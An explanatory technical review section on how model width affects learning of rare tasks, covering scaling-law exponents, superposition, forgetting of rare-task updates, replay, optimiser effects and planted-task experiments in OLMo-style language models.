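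These values are close to a prediction that Liu and colleagues made without fitting anything to text. The quantization model can match them too, but only with a suitable choice of skill frequencies. Wider models in these families are usually also deeper, so the measured exponent combines the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues argue that the part of the loss due to depth should fall at a similar rate, but they don't derive that rate.

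Shi and colleagues object that the analysis covers only the output layer. It treats tokens as the features, sets n to the vocabulary size and doesn't measure the intermediate layers, where a model would represent most of what it needs for a task such as addition. They conclude that the match supports an interpretation of the output layer but doesn't identify what makes loss fall in the network as a whole. They suggest that a stronger test would check whether measured overlap predicts how loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

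### A scaling law from a random graph

Barkeshli and colleagues used random walks to test the role of heavy tails without assuming anything about overlap. They built a graph of 8,192 points in which every pair had the same small probability of being linked. The result had 53,292 links, or about 13 neighbours per point. A walker moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step, and a two-layer transformer has to predict the next point. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of about 2.6, because any of the neighbours could come next.

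No part of these data follows a power law. All the points are about equally common, and so are the moves from each point. The graph's spectrum also lacks the power law that the spectral account requires. Yet excess loss fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 in model size and 0.75 in the amount of data. The squared error of the power-law fits was about a seventh of that of the best exponential fits for model size, and about a twenty-fourth for data.

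An exponential is only one alternative to a power law, and a limited range of sizes can't prove that a curve follows a power law exactly. But Barkeshli and colleagues report that the fits are about as good as those for natural language, so the same doubt would apply to the language results. They also tried a graph in which the number of links per point does follow a power law, and got similar results, with a slightly worse fit for model size.

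Superposition could explain the result, because any network with a width below 8,192 has to give the points overlapping codes, but the loss curves can't confirm this. The experiment also can't show whether larger models learn rarer tasks, since no point on the graph is much rarer than the others.

### Are the exponents always the same?

Liu and Gore go further and propose that current language models all share the same exponents. They call this neural scaling universality. In their formula, loss is

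L₀ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

where τ is training time weighted by step size, m is width and ℓ is the number of layers. The data and the details of the design change the coefficients c but not the exponents. They attribute the width term to superposition. The time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, because its gradients fade as the predictions become more confident. The depth term comes from many similar layers averaging out each other's errors.

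A model of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. When the shape is optimal, width and depth grow in proportion, so each grows as the cube root of the parameter count N, and the loss due to size falls as N^(−1/3). Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents for size and data are both close to 1/3. If both were exactly 1/3, the catch-up factor from the standard loss formula would be (1 + 1)³ = 8.

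The evidence is strongest for training time. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. Their Pythia evidence for width and depth is weaker because they fitted three numbers to only six models, but they got clearer results from the Chinchilla models. A third family, Farseer, can't be used to separate the effects of width and depth because the two are always proportional. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that earlier work on depth did not explain why the layers behave so similarly.

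Barkeshli and colleagues' other experiments are hard to reconcile with fixed exponents. They trained two-layer transformers on a series of increasingly realistic texts, starting with text in which each token depends only on the one before it. The average size exponent was 0.98 for this text, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and about 0.50 for both text generated by a two-layer transformer and real text. The network design stayed the same, so the change must come from the data. Liu and Gore could reply that their formula describes only large, well-trained models. They cite the random-graph experiments from the same paper as evidence that power laws can arise without power-law data, but the text experiments are evidence against their claim that data affect only the coefficients.

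They also suggest a way to combine the two views. The language statistics that Cagnetta and colleagues measured predict a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which Liu and Gore say matches early training. Later the loss falls faster, with an exponent closer to 1/3. The data may therefore determine the exponent while a model's predictions are still vague, and softmax may determine it once they become confident.

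### What heavy tails may still explain

These results show that loss can follow a power law even when the data don't. This happens with the random graph and with toy networks trained on features whose frequencies fall exponentially or linearly. Heavy tails may still contribute to the scaling of real language models, since a power law in feature frequencies does produce one in the loss when a network drops its rarest features. Frequencies can also still matter when features overlap. In Enoch and Dohmatob's word-pair model, the random codes overlap whenever there are more words than dimensions, yet the loss depends strongly on the Zipf exponent.

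Because of superposition, a small model's higher loss floor could come from noise spread over everything the network has stored, rather than from a lack of particular skills.

The results are also compatible with networks learning in order of frequency when the data are heavy-tailed, although in one experiment this happened only when the features didn't overlap. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a network on 1,024 features whose frequencies followed a power law. With a dimension for every feature, the network learned them one after another, starting with the most common. With 512 or fewer dimensions, it learned them all in parallel, and in the middle of training the loss fell roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. For one set of frequencies, the loss without overlap fell only as 1/t^0.09, so halving it would require multiplying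 the training time by about 2,000 instead of by 2.

Unlike this network, language models may still learn rare features later than common ones. The network's codes were random and fixed, so each update to a common feature also changed many rare ones, and the network couldn't give common features more room. Language models learn their codes, and the small GPT-2 model that Kunstner and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent still learned rare tokens more slowly than common ones, although it also had far more tokens than dimensions.

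## How frequent tasks overwrite what was learned about rare ones

Even in a narrow network, each rare example produces an update in the right direction, and a long run may include thousands of them. The utility ranking identifies which features the best possible network would keep, but it doesn't explain what happens to those updates. Huang and colleagues propose that in a small network, updates for frequent tasks undo each rare-task update before the next rare example arrives, so the network keeps starting again from almost nothing. A larger network retains part of each update and builds on it.

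### One neuron, two tasks

Their simplest model has a single neuron. The frequent task depends only on a direction a in the input, and the rare task only on a direction b at right angles to it. The neuron can point anywhere between the two:

u = cos θ × a + sin θ × b

At θ = 0° the neuron solves the frequent task perfectly, and at θ = 90° it solves the rare one. In between, it captures cos²θ of the frequent task's signal and sin²θ of the rare task's. The loss on each task is the share the neuron misses, which is sin²θ for the frequent task and cos²θ for the rare one.

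The slopes of these losses are sin 2θ and −sin 2θ. With step size η, a frequent example therefore changes θ by −η sin 2θ, and a rare example changes it by +η sin 2θ. The two pushes are equally strong, so only their frequencies matter. If a share p of the examples belongs to the frequent task and a share q to the rare one, the average change per update is

η(q − p) sin 2θ

This is negative whenever p is larger than q, so the neuron drifts towards the frequent task wherever it starts. With η = 0.001 and a 90:10 mixture, a neuron that starts at 89°, almost perfectly aligned with the rare task, reaches 1° after about 5,000 updates.

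Now suppose the neuron is close to θ = 0, a rare example tilts it slightly towards b, and G frequent examples follow. For small angles, sin 2θ is about 2θ, so each frequent update removes a fraction 2η of the tilt. What remains is

θ_G ≈ (1 − 2η)^G × θ_0 ≈ e^(−2ηG) × θ_0

With η = 0.001, 82% of the tilt remains after 100 updates on frequent tasks, and 8% remains after 1,280. The captured share of the rare task's signal is roughly the square of the tilt, so it falls faster, to 67% of its starting value after 100 updates and 0.6% after 1,280.

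### What a second neuron changes

With a second neuron, the first can stay aligned with a. If the second neuron starts in a direction that neither task uses, tilting it towards b doesn't change the frequent task's loss. Training on frequent examples therefore leaves the tilt unchanged, however long the gap between rare examples.

Learning can still be slow. In an input space of 1,024 dimensions, a random direction has a typical overlap of about 0.03 with b. Starting from there with η = 0.001, the neuron needs about 1,700 rare examples to get within 45° of b. That takes 17,000 updates if one example in 10 is rare, and 17 million if one in 10,000 is. But in this case frequency only affects how long the network takes to learn the task, whereas with one neuron it determines whether the network learns the task at all.

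An extra neuron in a real mixture is rarely idle, because frequent tasks have minor features too. Suppose the neuron currently holds a frequent feature of utility μ, and the rare feature has frequency π and strength λ. Frequent examples pull the neuron back with strength μ, while rare ones push it away with strength πλ, the rare feature's own utility. The average change per update becomes

η(πλ − μ) sin 2θ

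and the share of the tilt that survives G frequent updates is e^(−2ημG). Less useful frequent features therefore pull back more weakly. The table assumes one frequent task, with features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and a step size of 0.001.

| Width | Utility of the weakest stored feature | Tilt left after 1,280 frequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 85% |
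| 8 | 0.016 | 96% |
| 16 | 0.004 | 99% |

These percentages are for the part of a rare-task update that tilts the weakest stored feature. The parts that tilt stronger features disappear sooner.

Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a network of width N keeps a rare feature in place of a frequent one if the rare feature's utility, πλ, is higher than μ_N, the utility of the Nth most useful frequent feature. Otherwise, frequent examples eventually restore the frequent feature. In the earlier three-task example, the network keeps the rare task's first feature at width 6.

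### Weak gradients or a weak pull?

Huang and colleagues describe the benefit of size in a slightly different way. They say that a large network learns its frequent tasks so well that their gradients become weak and stop overwriting anything else. The theorem behind this concerns the residual δ, the part of the frequent tasks' signal that the network hasn't yet captured:

size of the frequent tasks' gradient ≤ 2 × √(μ₁ × δ)

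Here μ₁ is the highest utility of any frequent feature. The gradient comes from the overlap between what the network has stored and what it is missing, so it can't be large when little is missing. If μ₁ is 0.7, the gradient's upper limit is 0.17 for a residual of 0.01 and 0.017 for a residual of 0.0001. A corollary is that a wide enough network can bring the residual below any positive value, and so have a correspondingly weak gradient.

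The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish the explanation, because it only gives an upper limit on the gradient. A small network can have a large residual and no frequent-task gradient. For example, if the frequent task has a hundred other features, the single neuron at θ = 0 misses all of them, but turning it slightly wouldn't reduce the loss, so the gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero at any width once the network holds the N most useful frequent features, so small and large networks that have settled on their frequent tasks don't differ in this gradient.

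After a rare example moves the network, the frequent tasks' gradient is no longer zero. It pulls the network back, overwriting what was learned about the rare task. The strength of this pull depends on the utility of the displaced feature. In the table above, a tilt of 0.1 radians produces a pull of about 0.2 at width 1 and about 0.0008 at width 16. With an idle neuron, there is no pull. The residual is only a rough guide to the pull's strength.

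A large residual could also do harm through noise. In a finite batch, features the network lacks look slightly correlated with ones it has, which shifts its parameters randomly. The theorem doesn't cover this noise because it is about averages over all possible examples.

The experiments on the residual don't distinguish between these possibilities. In four mixtures of 32 tasks, the network's signal for the rarest task stayed near zero while the residual was above a predicted value, and rose steeply once the residual was below that value. But the researchers lowered the residual by widening the networks, which also lowers the utility of the weakest stored feature. A better test would change the residual at a fixed width, for example by adding or removing weak frequent features that the network has no room for.

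### Does the gap between rare examples matter?

The condition πλ > μ_N gives the same threshold as the utility ranking, because a rare feature is among the N most useful exactly when its utility is higher than that of the Nth frequent one. So in this linear network, the account of overwriting doesn't change the prediction of which tasks the network learns.

Overwriting explains why a narrow network ends training without rare features. If it picks one up by chance, or starts out with one, it will lose it. This is why more data with the same mix of tasks doesn't help. It is also consistent with the million-step runs, in which tasks the network had no room for never improved. The account also predicts how fast a network should lose a rare feature, which researchers can measure.

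But the theory doesn't imply that long gaps are what prevent learning. Compare two schedules with the same share π of rare examples. In one, every batch contains that share. In the other, the rare examples arrive together in every Gth batch. Over G batches, frequent examples shrink a small tilt by a factor of e^(−2ημG) and rare examples enlarge it by a factor of e^(2ηπλG), and this holds for both schedules. The net effect is

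e^(2ηG(πλ − μ))

which is above 1 only if πλ is larger than μ, however the examples are spaced. Losing 92% of the tilt over a gap of 1,280 updates sounds fatal, but a burst of rare examples that multiplied the remainder by 13 would make up for it. In a narrow network the burst isn't strong enough to do this, for the same reason that evenly spread examples aren't.

Huang and colleagues directly tested the effect of gaps between rare examples. They used the mixture in which the rarest of 32 tasks made up about 0.06% of the examples. With 512 examples per batch, that task would normally appear about once in three batches. They withheld it for between 64 and 1,280 steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch, so that total exposure stayed the same. That batch contained about 20 rare examples after a gap of 64 steps and about 400 after 1,280. They repeated the test at network widths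 of 32, 96, 128, 192 and 256.

The narrow networks briefly encoded the rare task after each burst but lost nearly all of it before the next, while the wide networks kept most of what they gained and built on it with each burst. Longer gaps between bursts reduced the rare-task signal at the end of training at every width, but far more steeply in the narrow networks. The signal for frequent tasks hardly changed. In a second version, with tasks of unequal complexity, medium-width networks learned the lowest-utility task only when the gaps were short, and the narrowest networks never learned it.

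These are direct observations of overwriting, and the utility ranking alone does not explain the medium-width result. Task frequencies, and therefore utilities, were the same for every gap length, but whether the network learned the task depended on the gap length.

The linear theory predicts no such effect, so something else in the training must produce it. The optimiser is a likely cause. All the toy runs used AdamW, a version of Adam, and clipped large gradients, both of which limit how far a single batch can move the network. With Adam's default settings, a parameter that gets a gradient only from a burst every 1,280 updates moves about 27 step sizes per burst, however many rare examples the burst contains. A weak but steady gradient would move it one step size per update, or 1,280 over the same period. The parameters in the experiment also got gradients from frequent tasks, so the real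 difference was probably smaller. But the network may have learned less from the rare examples because they were concentrated in bursts, as well as having more time to forget them.

This weakening would affect networks of every width, so it can't by itself explain the advantage of the wide ones. A network with spare capacity can still learn from weakened bursts because the frequent tasks don't overwrite what it learns, while a network close to the threshold can't. Repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent and no clipping would show how much of the gap effect is due to forgetting.

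### Earlier research on forgetting

Researchers have studied overwriting since around 1990 under the name catastrophic forgetting. They usually train a network on one task and then on another, so the first task disappears from the data completely. A rare task in a mixture is a milder case, because the network trains without it only during the short gaps between its examples.

Gradient starvation is a related but different mechanism. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the way frequent features can deprive less frequent ones of gradient. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues explain that this happens when two features appear in the same examples. Once the network classifies an example correctly using the feature it learned first, the example's gradient almost vanishes and the other feature gets little training. With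 two classes, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the right answer, so it is 50 times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5. A rare task with its own examples doesn't have this problem, because its gradient stays strong until the network learns it. Extra width doesn't prevent gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on a problem with two input dimensions, and it still relied on only one dimension, even after longer training or a switch to Adam.

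The evidence on whether larger networks forget less is mixed. According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that pretrained models forget less as they grow, and suggested that larger models represent different inputs in directions closer to right angles. In the same year, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that wide networks forget less than deep ones with the same number of parameters. But *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites work in which size helped only pretrained models, not those trained from scratch, and other work in which longer training removed the benefit. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) compared four sizes of an image classifier and found little difference, except that the largest forgot hard examples more slowly. All four may have had more capacity than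 the task required. This would fit the linear theory, in which extra width stops improving retention once the network can keep every useful feature.

### How language models forget facts

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how models learn and forget individual facts. They resumed training two partly trained models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to the training data. Most passages appeared ten times, 100 updates apart, either word for word or paraphrased. The probability that the models gave to the right completions rose after each appearance, then fell.

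The share of the gain that survived fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. In the 7-billion-parameter model, each tenfold increase in updates typically erased about a fifth to a quarter of the original gain. This is logarithmic decay, although Chang and colleagues call it a power law. It also differs from the exponential decay of the one-neuron model, because the larger model forgets about as much between updates 100 and 1,000 as between 10 and 100. The linear theory could produce something similar if each update tilted many stored features at once. The parts of that change that displaced useful features would fade quickly, while the parts that displaced nearly useless ones would last much longer.

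Chang and colleagues use the fitted line to estimate how long a model takes to lose the whole gain. They suggest that a model can never learn a fact if the gaps between its appearances are longer than this. For word-for-word recall of repeated passages, the estimate for the half-trained 7-billion-parameter model is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 updates. They followed the models for only about 1,500 updates after the last insertion, so the estimate depends on the line continuing unchanged for about 16 times as long.

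The paper doesn't discuss how size affected forgetting, but its figures allow a comparison. The slopes were similar in the two models. The estimated time to lose everything was about 2 to 37 times as long for the larger model in all twelve comparisons at the middle and late stages of training. However, at the late stage the published training schedule gave the smaller model more than twice the step size of the larger one, and larger steps speed up forgetting. A clearer difference was that the larger model gained more from each appearance of a passage, even when the two models had the same step size. Larger models may therefore learn rare facts partly because they learn more from each example, and not only because they forget less.

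Chang and colleagues also recommend large batches. When they reduced the batch from 2,048 passages to 128, the estimated time to lose everything fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. But training with the smaller batch makes 16 times as many updates from the same text, and they kept the step size fixed. The time fell only from about 25,000 updates to 11,000. This agrees with e^(−2ηG), in which forgetting depends on the number and size of the updates.

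A smaller batch also strengthens learning, because each passage counts for more in the average gradient. The models did gain more from each appearance when the batch was small. In the linear theory, this stronger learning exactly cancels the faster forgetting, so it is still unclear whether large batches let real models learn rarer facts. Gu and colleagues found the same thresholds in their biography experiments at batch sizes that differed by a factor of four, which suggests that the effect is small.

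### Replay and spare capacity

If a network forgets a task because the task is missing from its training, putting the task back, which researchers call replay, should help. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, showed that a language model can produce its own replay data. Before training a model on something new, they saved a copy and sampled text from it. They then penalised the model for changing its predictions on that text.

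In one test, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks on three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1,000. Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on each earlier task, but replaying samples generated by the model itself preserved its accuracy on all of them. Replay also nearly eliminated forgetting in a model with 205 million parameters when its training moved from general web text to mathematics.

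Replay stopped working when the model had little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million parameters, mostly on English, and then trained them on Spanish. With replay, a model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter couldn't, and stronger replay preserved its English only by making it learn less Spanish. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less both with and without replay, but replay reduced forgetting much more than size did.

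Size therefore isn't the only way to prevent forgetting, but a full model can't avoid the trade-off. The linear theory would predict this. Replay keeps the old task's frequency from falling to zero, which maintains the utility of its features, but it doesn't create room for more features. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 50 million parameters and a single new task. The researchers also inferred how full a model was from its size and training instead of measuring it.

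Self-generated replay also wouldn't help a small model learn the rare tasks it missed, because a model can only sample what it has already learned, and it samples rare material rarely. If a small model has never learned to compare two planted tokens, its own text won't contain correct comparisons. Replay would have to use real examples of the task, which would make the task more frequent in training.

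Early learning can also interfere with later learning. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained image classifiers on random labels for 30,000 updates and then mostly on correct labels for another 120,000. Narrow networks stopped reproducing the random labels but remained less accurate than identical networks that had started with correct labels. Wide networks recovered almost completely. As width increased, the neurons most active on the early data overlapped less with those most active on the later data, which suggests that wide networks can use fresh neurons where narrow ones have to repurpose old ones.

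Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with up to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish before English. These models predicted English worse than models that saw English first, but they had also seen much less of it: English made up about 38% of their updates, compared with 88% for the English-first models. Replacing a random 30% of all updates with English throughout training reduced the gap and lowered the average loss over both kinds of text. Harwani and Zheng credit early exposure to English with stopping the first kind of text from taking up all the capacity. But the replacement also raised the share of English updates to about 56%, so the experiment doesn't show whether timing or frequency was responsible. Either way, a model of fixed size recovered part of what looked like an advantage of scale.

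### Changing the optimiser

A smaller step size slows forgetting, but it also slows learning. Marek and colleagues found that models forgot less when they learned Spanish with smaller steps, though each further reduction helped less. Halving the step size also roughly doubled the number of steps needed. With replay, the models could take large steps without the usual forgetting.

The choice of pretraining optimiser can also affect how easily a model forgets. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares AdamW with an optimiser that seeks parameter values where the loss stays low even if those values change slightly. Among models with 60 million parameters pretrained on 192 billion tokens, those trained with the second optimiser forgot less when they reached the same performance on new data. Their pretraining loss was no better, and sometimes worse. So models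 of the same size can differ in how much they forget, even when this can't be seen from their overall loss.

Muon acts on rare tasks more directly. For each grid of parameters, it splits the gradient into independent directions and gives them all the same strength. If a common fact contributes a direction of strength 0.99 and a rare fact one of strength 0.01, gradient descent moves 99 times as far along the first, while Muon moves equally far along both. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* tests this with a 160-million-parameter model on questions about more than 200,000 invented people whose frequencies followed a power law. Muon, Adam and gradient descent with momentum all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most common people. On the rarest, Muon did clearly better than Adam, and gradient descent did worst. Most of the gain came from the parts of the network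 thought to store facts.

All these runs used the same model size, so some failures on rare facts that seem to come from too few parameters are caused by the optimiser. But the accompanying proof that Muon learns common and rare facts almost equally well assumes at least one dimension per fact, so no fact has to displace another and the only obstacle is slow learning. In Huang and colleagues' linear network, a better optimiser can't increase the number of features the network can hold. To find out how far Muon can replace size in a language model, researchers would need to train models of several sizes with both optimisers on a mixture too large for the smaller ones to store.

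## Rare tasks planted in language-model pretraining

Most of the direct evidence for overwriting comes from linear networks that learn only artificial regression tasks. Huang and colleagues used their planted comparison task and a second task on addition to test whether language models behave the same way. They tracked both tasks through training, from the models' answers down to the gradients on individual neurons.

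### Two tasks in arbitrary words

The five models follow the design of OLMo, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They were trained on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, a public text dataset.

| Model | Parameters | Width | Layers | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7.0 million | 64 | 8 | 30,000 |
| 20M | 29 million | 192 | 16 | 7,300 |
| 300M | 371 million | 1,024 | 16 | 560 |
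| 1B | 1.28 billion | 2,048 | 16 | 164 |
| 4B | 4.71 billion | 4,096 | 16 | 45 |

The last column assumes that each model was trained on all 210 billion tokens. The sizes in the model names are smaller than the parameter counts because they exclude the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. Those parameters make up nearly half of the smallest model.

Huang and colleagues drew 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and gave each a secret number from 0 to 99. Each instance of a task is three tokens long. In the comparison task, the third token shows whether the first token's number is smaller than the second's. In "address analyze pony", "pony" means that it is smaller, and in "cavities misconduct provisional", "provisional" means that it is not. In the addition task, the third token stands for the sum of the two numbers modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits, so 70 + 50 gives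 20. The ordinary meanings of the words don't help, so a model has to learn the numbers from the instances.

Each task has 5,000 training pairs and 5,000 test pairs, and guessing is right only 1% of the time on addition. A model could memorise the training answers, but a rule takes less storage. The 5,000 comparison answers contain about 5,000 bits and the 5,000 addition answers about 33,000, while the order of 100 tokens contains only about 525. To use a rule, a model must also store how to compare or add, but it needs to store this only once.

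A model can score well on the test pairs without finding the hidden numbers. If the split was random, about half of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set. A model could memorise the training pairs and learn only that swapping the two tokens reverses a comparison and leaves a sum unchanged. It would then score about 75% on comparison and 50% on addition.

### How often the tasks appeared

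Each instance replaced the first few tokens of a passage, so a batch of 1,024 passages could hold at most 1,024 instances. Huang and colleagues give the range of frequencies as 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 7.8 × 10⁻³, or roughly one instance every ten batches to 1,000 per batch. The lower figure is correct as a per-token frequency, but the upper one can't be, because it would mean about 33,000 instances per batch. The number of instances per batch is therefore more reliable.

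Passages were 4,096 tokens long in the comparison runs and 1,024 in the addition runs, so the same number of instances per batch makes addition four times as frequent per token:

| Instances per batch | Comparison, per token | Addition, per token | Appearances of each training pair in 50,000 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
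| 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 |

To check that these frequencies are realistic, Huang and colleagues also tracked two tasks that Dolma already contains. One is completing "it has increased from x to" with a larger number, and the other is adding two numbers below 100. They counted only exact wordings, so the natural tasks are probably more common than their counts. The models learned the planted comparison task and the two natural tasks in order of frequency.

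### Which models learned the tasks

Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did, on the test pairs as well as the training pairs. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* reports that almost all the successful runs in the grids of results used larger models and higher frequencies.

Only the larger models showed grokking on addition, and only when addition was common enough in the training data. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to get new ones right.

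Rarity can't fully explain why the small models failed at addition. At 1,000 instances per batch, nearly every passage would begin with a sum, and each training pair would appear about 10,000 times. A small network may also be able to represent the solution, since much smaller transformers have grokked modular addition when trained on it alone. The training settings may be partly responsible, because the time a network takes to grok depends heavily on step size and weight decay.

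Huang and colleagues suggest that memorisation is a necessary stage in learning a rare task, because a model has to retain individual instances until it has enough to find the pattern. The addition runs fit this idea, but memorisation coming first doesn't show that it was necessary. The experiment also makes memorising unusually useful, because the same 5,000 pairs are repeated, whereas a rare task in ordinary text may look different each time. Something similar may still happen in ordinary pretraining, where *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports "local grokking". *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for delayed generalisation in grammar.

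### Slow learning or a lasting limit?

To test whether smaller models learn the comparison task more slowly or hit a lasting limit, Huang and colleagues plotted each model's loss on the task against its loss on ordinary web text. If larger models only learn everything faster, models of all sizes should follow the same curve, with larger ones moving along it faster. The models did roughly share a curve at 10 to 100 instances per batch, but at one instance per batch the smaller models left the curve one by one and their loss on the task levelled off.

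Comparing models at the same loss on web text favors the small ones, because they need more training to reach that loss and so train on more instances of the planted task. At one instance per batch, they were still worse at the task. The larger models also did better for the same amount of compute, even though the 300M model can then train on about 3.4 times as many tokens as the 1B model, and so on 3.4 times as many instances.

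The small models followed the shared curve when the task was more common, so their plateaus at the lowest of these frequencies are unlikely to come from an inability to represent comparisons. However, a small model ends training with a higher loss on web text, so it gets less far along the curve and can still end up worse at the task. The shared curve doesn't establish Huang and colleagues' conclusion that size only improves sample efficiency in this range.

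The plateaus were also at different levels. Comparison depends on a single feature, the position of each token in the hidden order. In the linear theory, a network eventually either keeps a feature or loses it, so the loss on comparison should end up near zero or near 0.69, the level of guessing. A language model can instead learn the order roughly. If it learns only whether each token is in the upper or lower half, it can answer half of the pairs and has to guess the rest, for an accuracy of 75% and a loss of about 0.35. With ten bands instead of two, accuracy rises to 95% and loss falls to 0.07. The intermediate plateaus could therefore mean that smaller models store the order with more noise, as they would if features overlap. They could also mean that the models were still learning very slowly when training stopped.

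Huang and colleagues don't report the sharper test suggested earlier, which keeps the number of examples fixed. It would compare a small model after 5,000 batches with ten examples each and after 50,000 batches with one each.

### The same frequency with longer gaps

As in the toy experiments, Huang and colleagues varied the gaps between rare examples while keeping the average frequency fixed. They inserted N comparison instances every N batches, with N set to 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones left the models with a higher loss on the task.

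Forgetting would produce this result, but so would Adam, which limits how much a network can learn from a single burst. Huang and colleagues also shortened the passages to 512 tokens to save compute. At that length, one instance per batch is a frequency of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per token. This is eight times the frequency at which the smaller models had levelled off, and close to the frequency at which models of all sizes followed the same curve. The experiment therefore shows that gaps can matter, but not that they caused the plateaus.

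When a burst of 100 instances was planted every 100 batches, the loss on the test pairs fell further in larger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to better retention. But the larger models may also have learned more from each burst, as Chang and colleagues found for invented facts. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the loss just before and just after each burst.

### Finding the hidden numbers inside a model

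Huang and colleagues also looked for the features that a model uses to solve the tasks. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which tests whether changing a model's internal state along one direction changes its answer as expected.

Suppose the model is comparing 20 with 50, so the right answer is "smaller". Huang and colleagues also run it on another pair whose first number is 80. They then copy the state of the first token from the second run into the first, but only along one direction. If that direction carries the token's number, the model should behave as if it were comparing 80 with 50 and change its answer. After training the search on 1,000 such cases, they found a direction in the first layer for which the swap gave the expected answer 96% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model uses the direction, because the swap changes the answer.

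The search requires a model that has already learned the task, so Huang and colleagues compared all the models using a simpler measure of how well a linear formula could recover the order of the tokens from the 50 directions along which a model's representations varied most. A formula with 50 inputs fitted to 100 tokens can account for about half of the variance even if the inputs are random, so the differences between models are more informative than the scores.

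For addition, they looked for Fourier features, which represent numbers as angles on a circle. If each step from one number to the next is 3.6°, then 70 is at 252° and 50 is at 180°. Adding the angles gives 432°, the same position as 72°, which is the angle for 20, the sum of 70 and 50 modulo 100. Neighbouring numbers are hard to tell apart at 3.6°, so networks also use circles with steps that are multiples of 3.6°. If the step is 7 times as large, neighbours are 25.2° apart.

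To count these features, Huang and colleagues averaged a layer's representations over all pairs with the same answer, which gave 100 averages. They measured how much of the variation between the averages followed a wave of each frequency. If the variation were spread evenly, each frequency would account for 2/99 of it, or about 2%. They counted a frequency as a feature if it accounted for more than twice that, and added up the counts across all layers.

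Larger models and models that saw the tasks more often acquired these features faster, and the features were strongest in the models with high test accuracy. For addition, part of the smallest model's disadvantage may come from the counting method, which counts a feature once for every layer where it appears. The smallest model has only 8 layers, while the others have 16. The evidence for the Fourier features is also less direct, because the count shows that they are present but not that the model uses them to add.

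### Does ordinary text push against the task?

Of the OLMo experiments, the gradient measurements come closest to testing overwriting directly. Huang and colleagues used three models that received 100 comparison instances every 100 batches. In each model, they selected the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients on the task. They used the gradient of the task's loss over all 10,000 instances as a reference direction and measured the cosine similarity between it and the batch gradients. Cosine similarity is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

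| Model | Whole batch, when it contained the task | Ordinary text only |
|---|---|---|
| 20M | fluctuated widely | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300M | 0.04 ± 0.04 | close to 0 |
| 1B | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the 1B model, batches that contained the task produced a clear gradient in the task's direction, and ordinary text had almost no effect in that direction. In the 20M model, much of the gradient's similarity to the task's direction came from ordinary text, even in batches that contained the task. Huang and colleagues conclude that ordinary text interferes with the task in the small model but hardly at all in the large one.

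The 20M model's average similarity of 0.10 is positive, so on average its updates for ordinary text moved it towards solving the task. In the one-neuron model, frequent examples pull the neuron back after a rare one, which would make the similarity negative. The average is therefore not evidence of overwriting. Still, if the similarities are roughly normally distributed, about one batch in eight moved the model away from solving the task. The Decoder describes the effect as pushes in random directions, and enough of these could erase a small gain. Researchers could test for systematic overwriting by checking whether the similarity turns negative in the batches just after each burst.

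Some of the difference between the models would appear even if the gradients had random directions, because the typical overlap between random directions in d dimensions shrinks as 1/√d. Each first-layer neuron has one incoming weight per dimension of the network's width, which is 192 in the 20M model and 2,048 in the 1B model. For the same number of neurons, the larger model's gradients therefore have 10.7 times as many dimensions, and the spread should be √10.7, or 3.3, times as large in the smaller model. Multiplying the 1B model's spread of 0.02 by 3.3 gives about 0.065, which is most of the 0.09 measured in the 20M model. Random directions don't explain the positive average.

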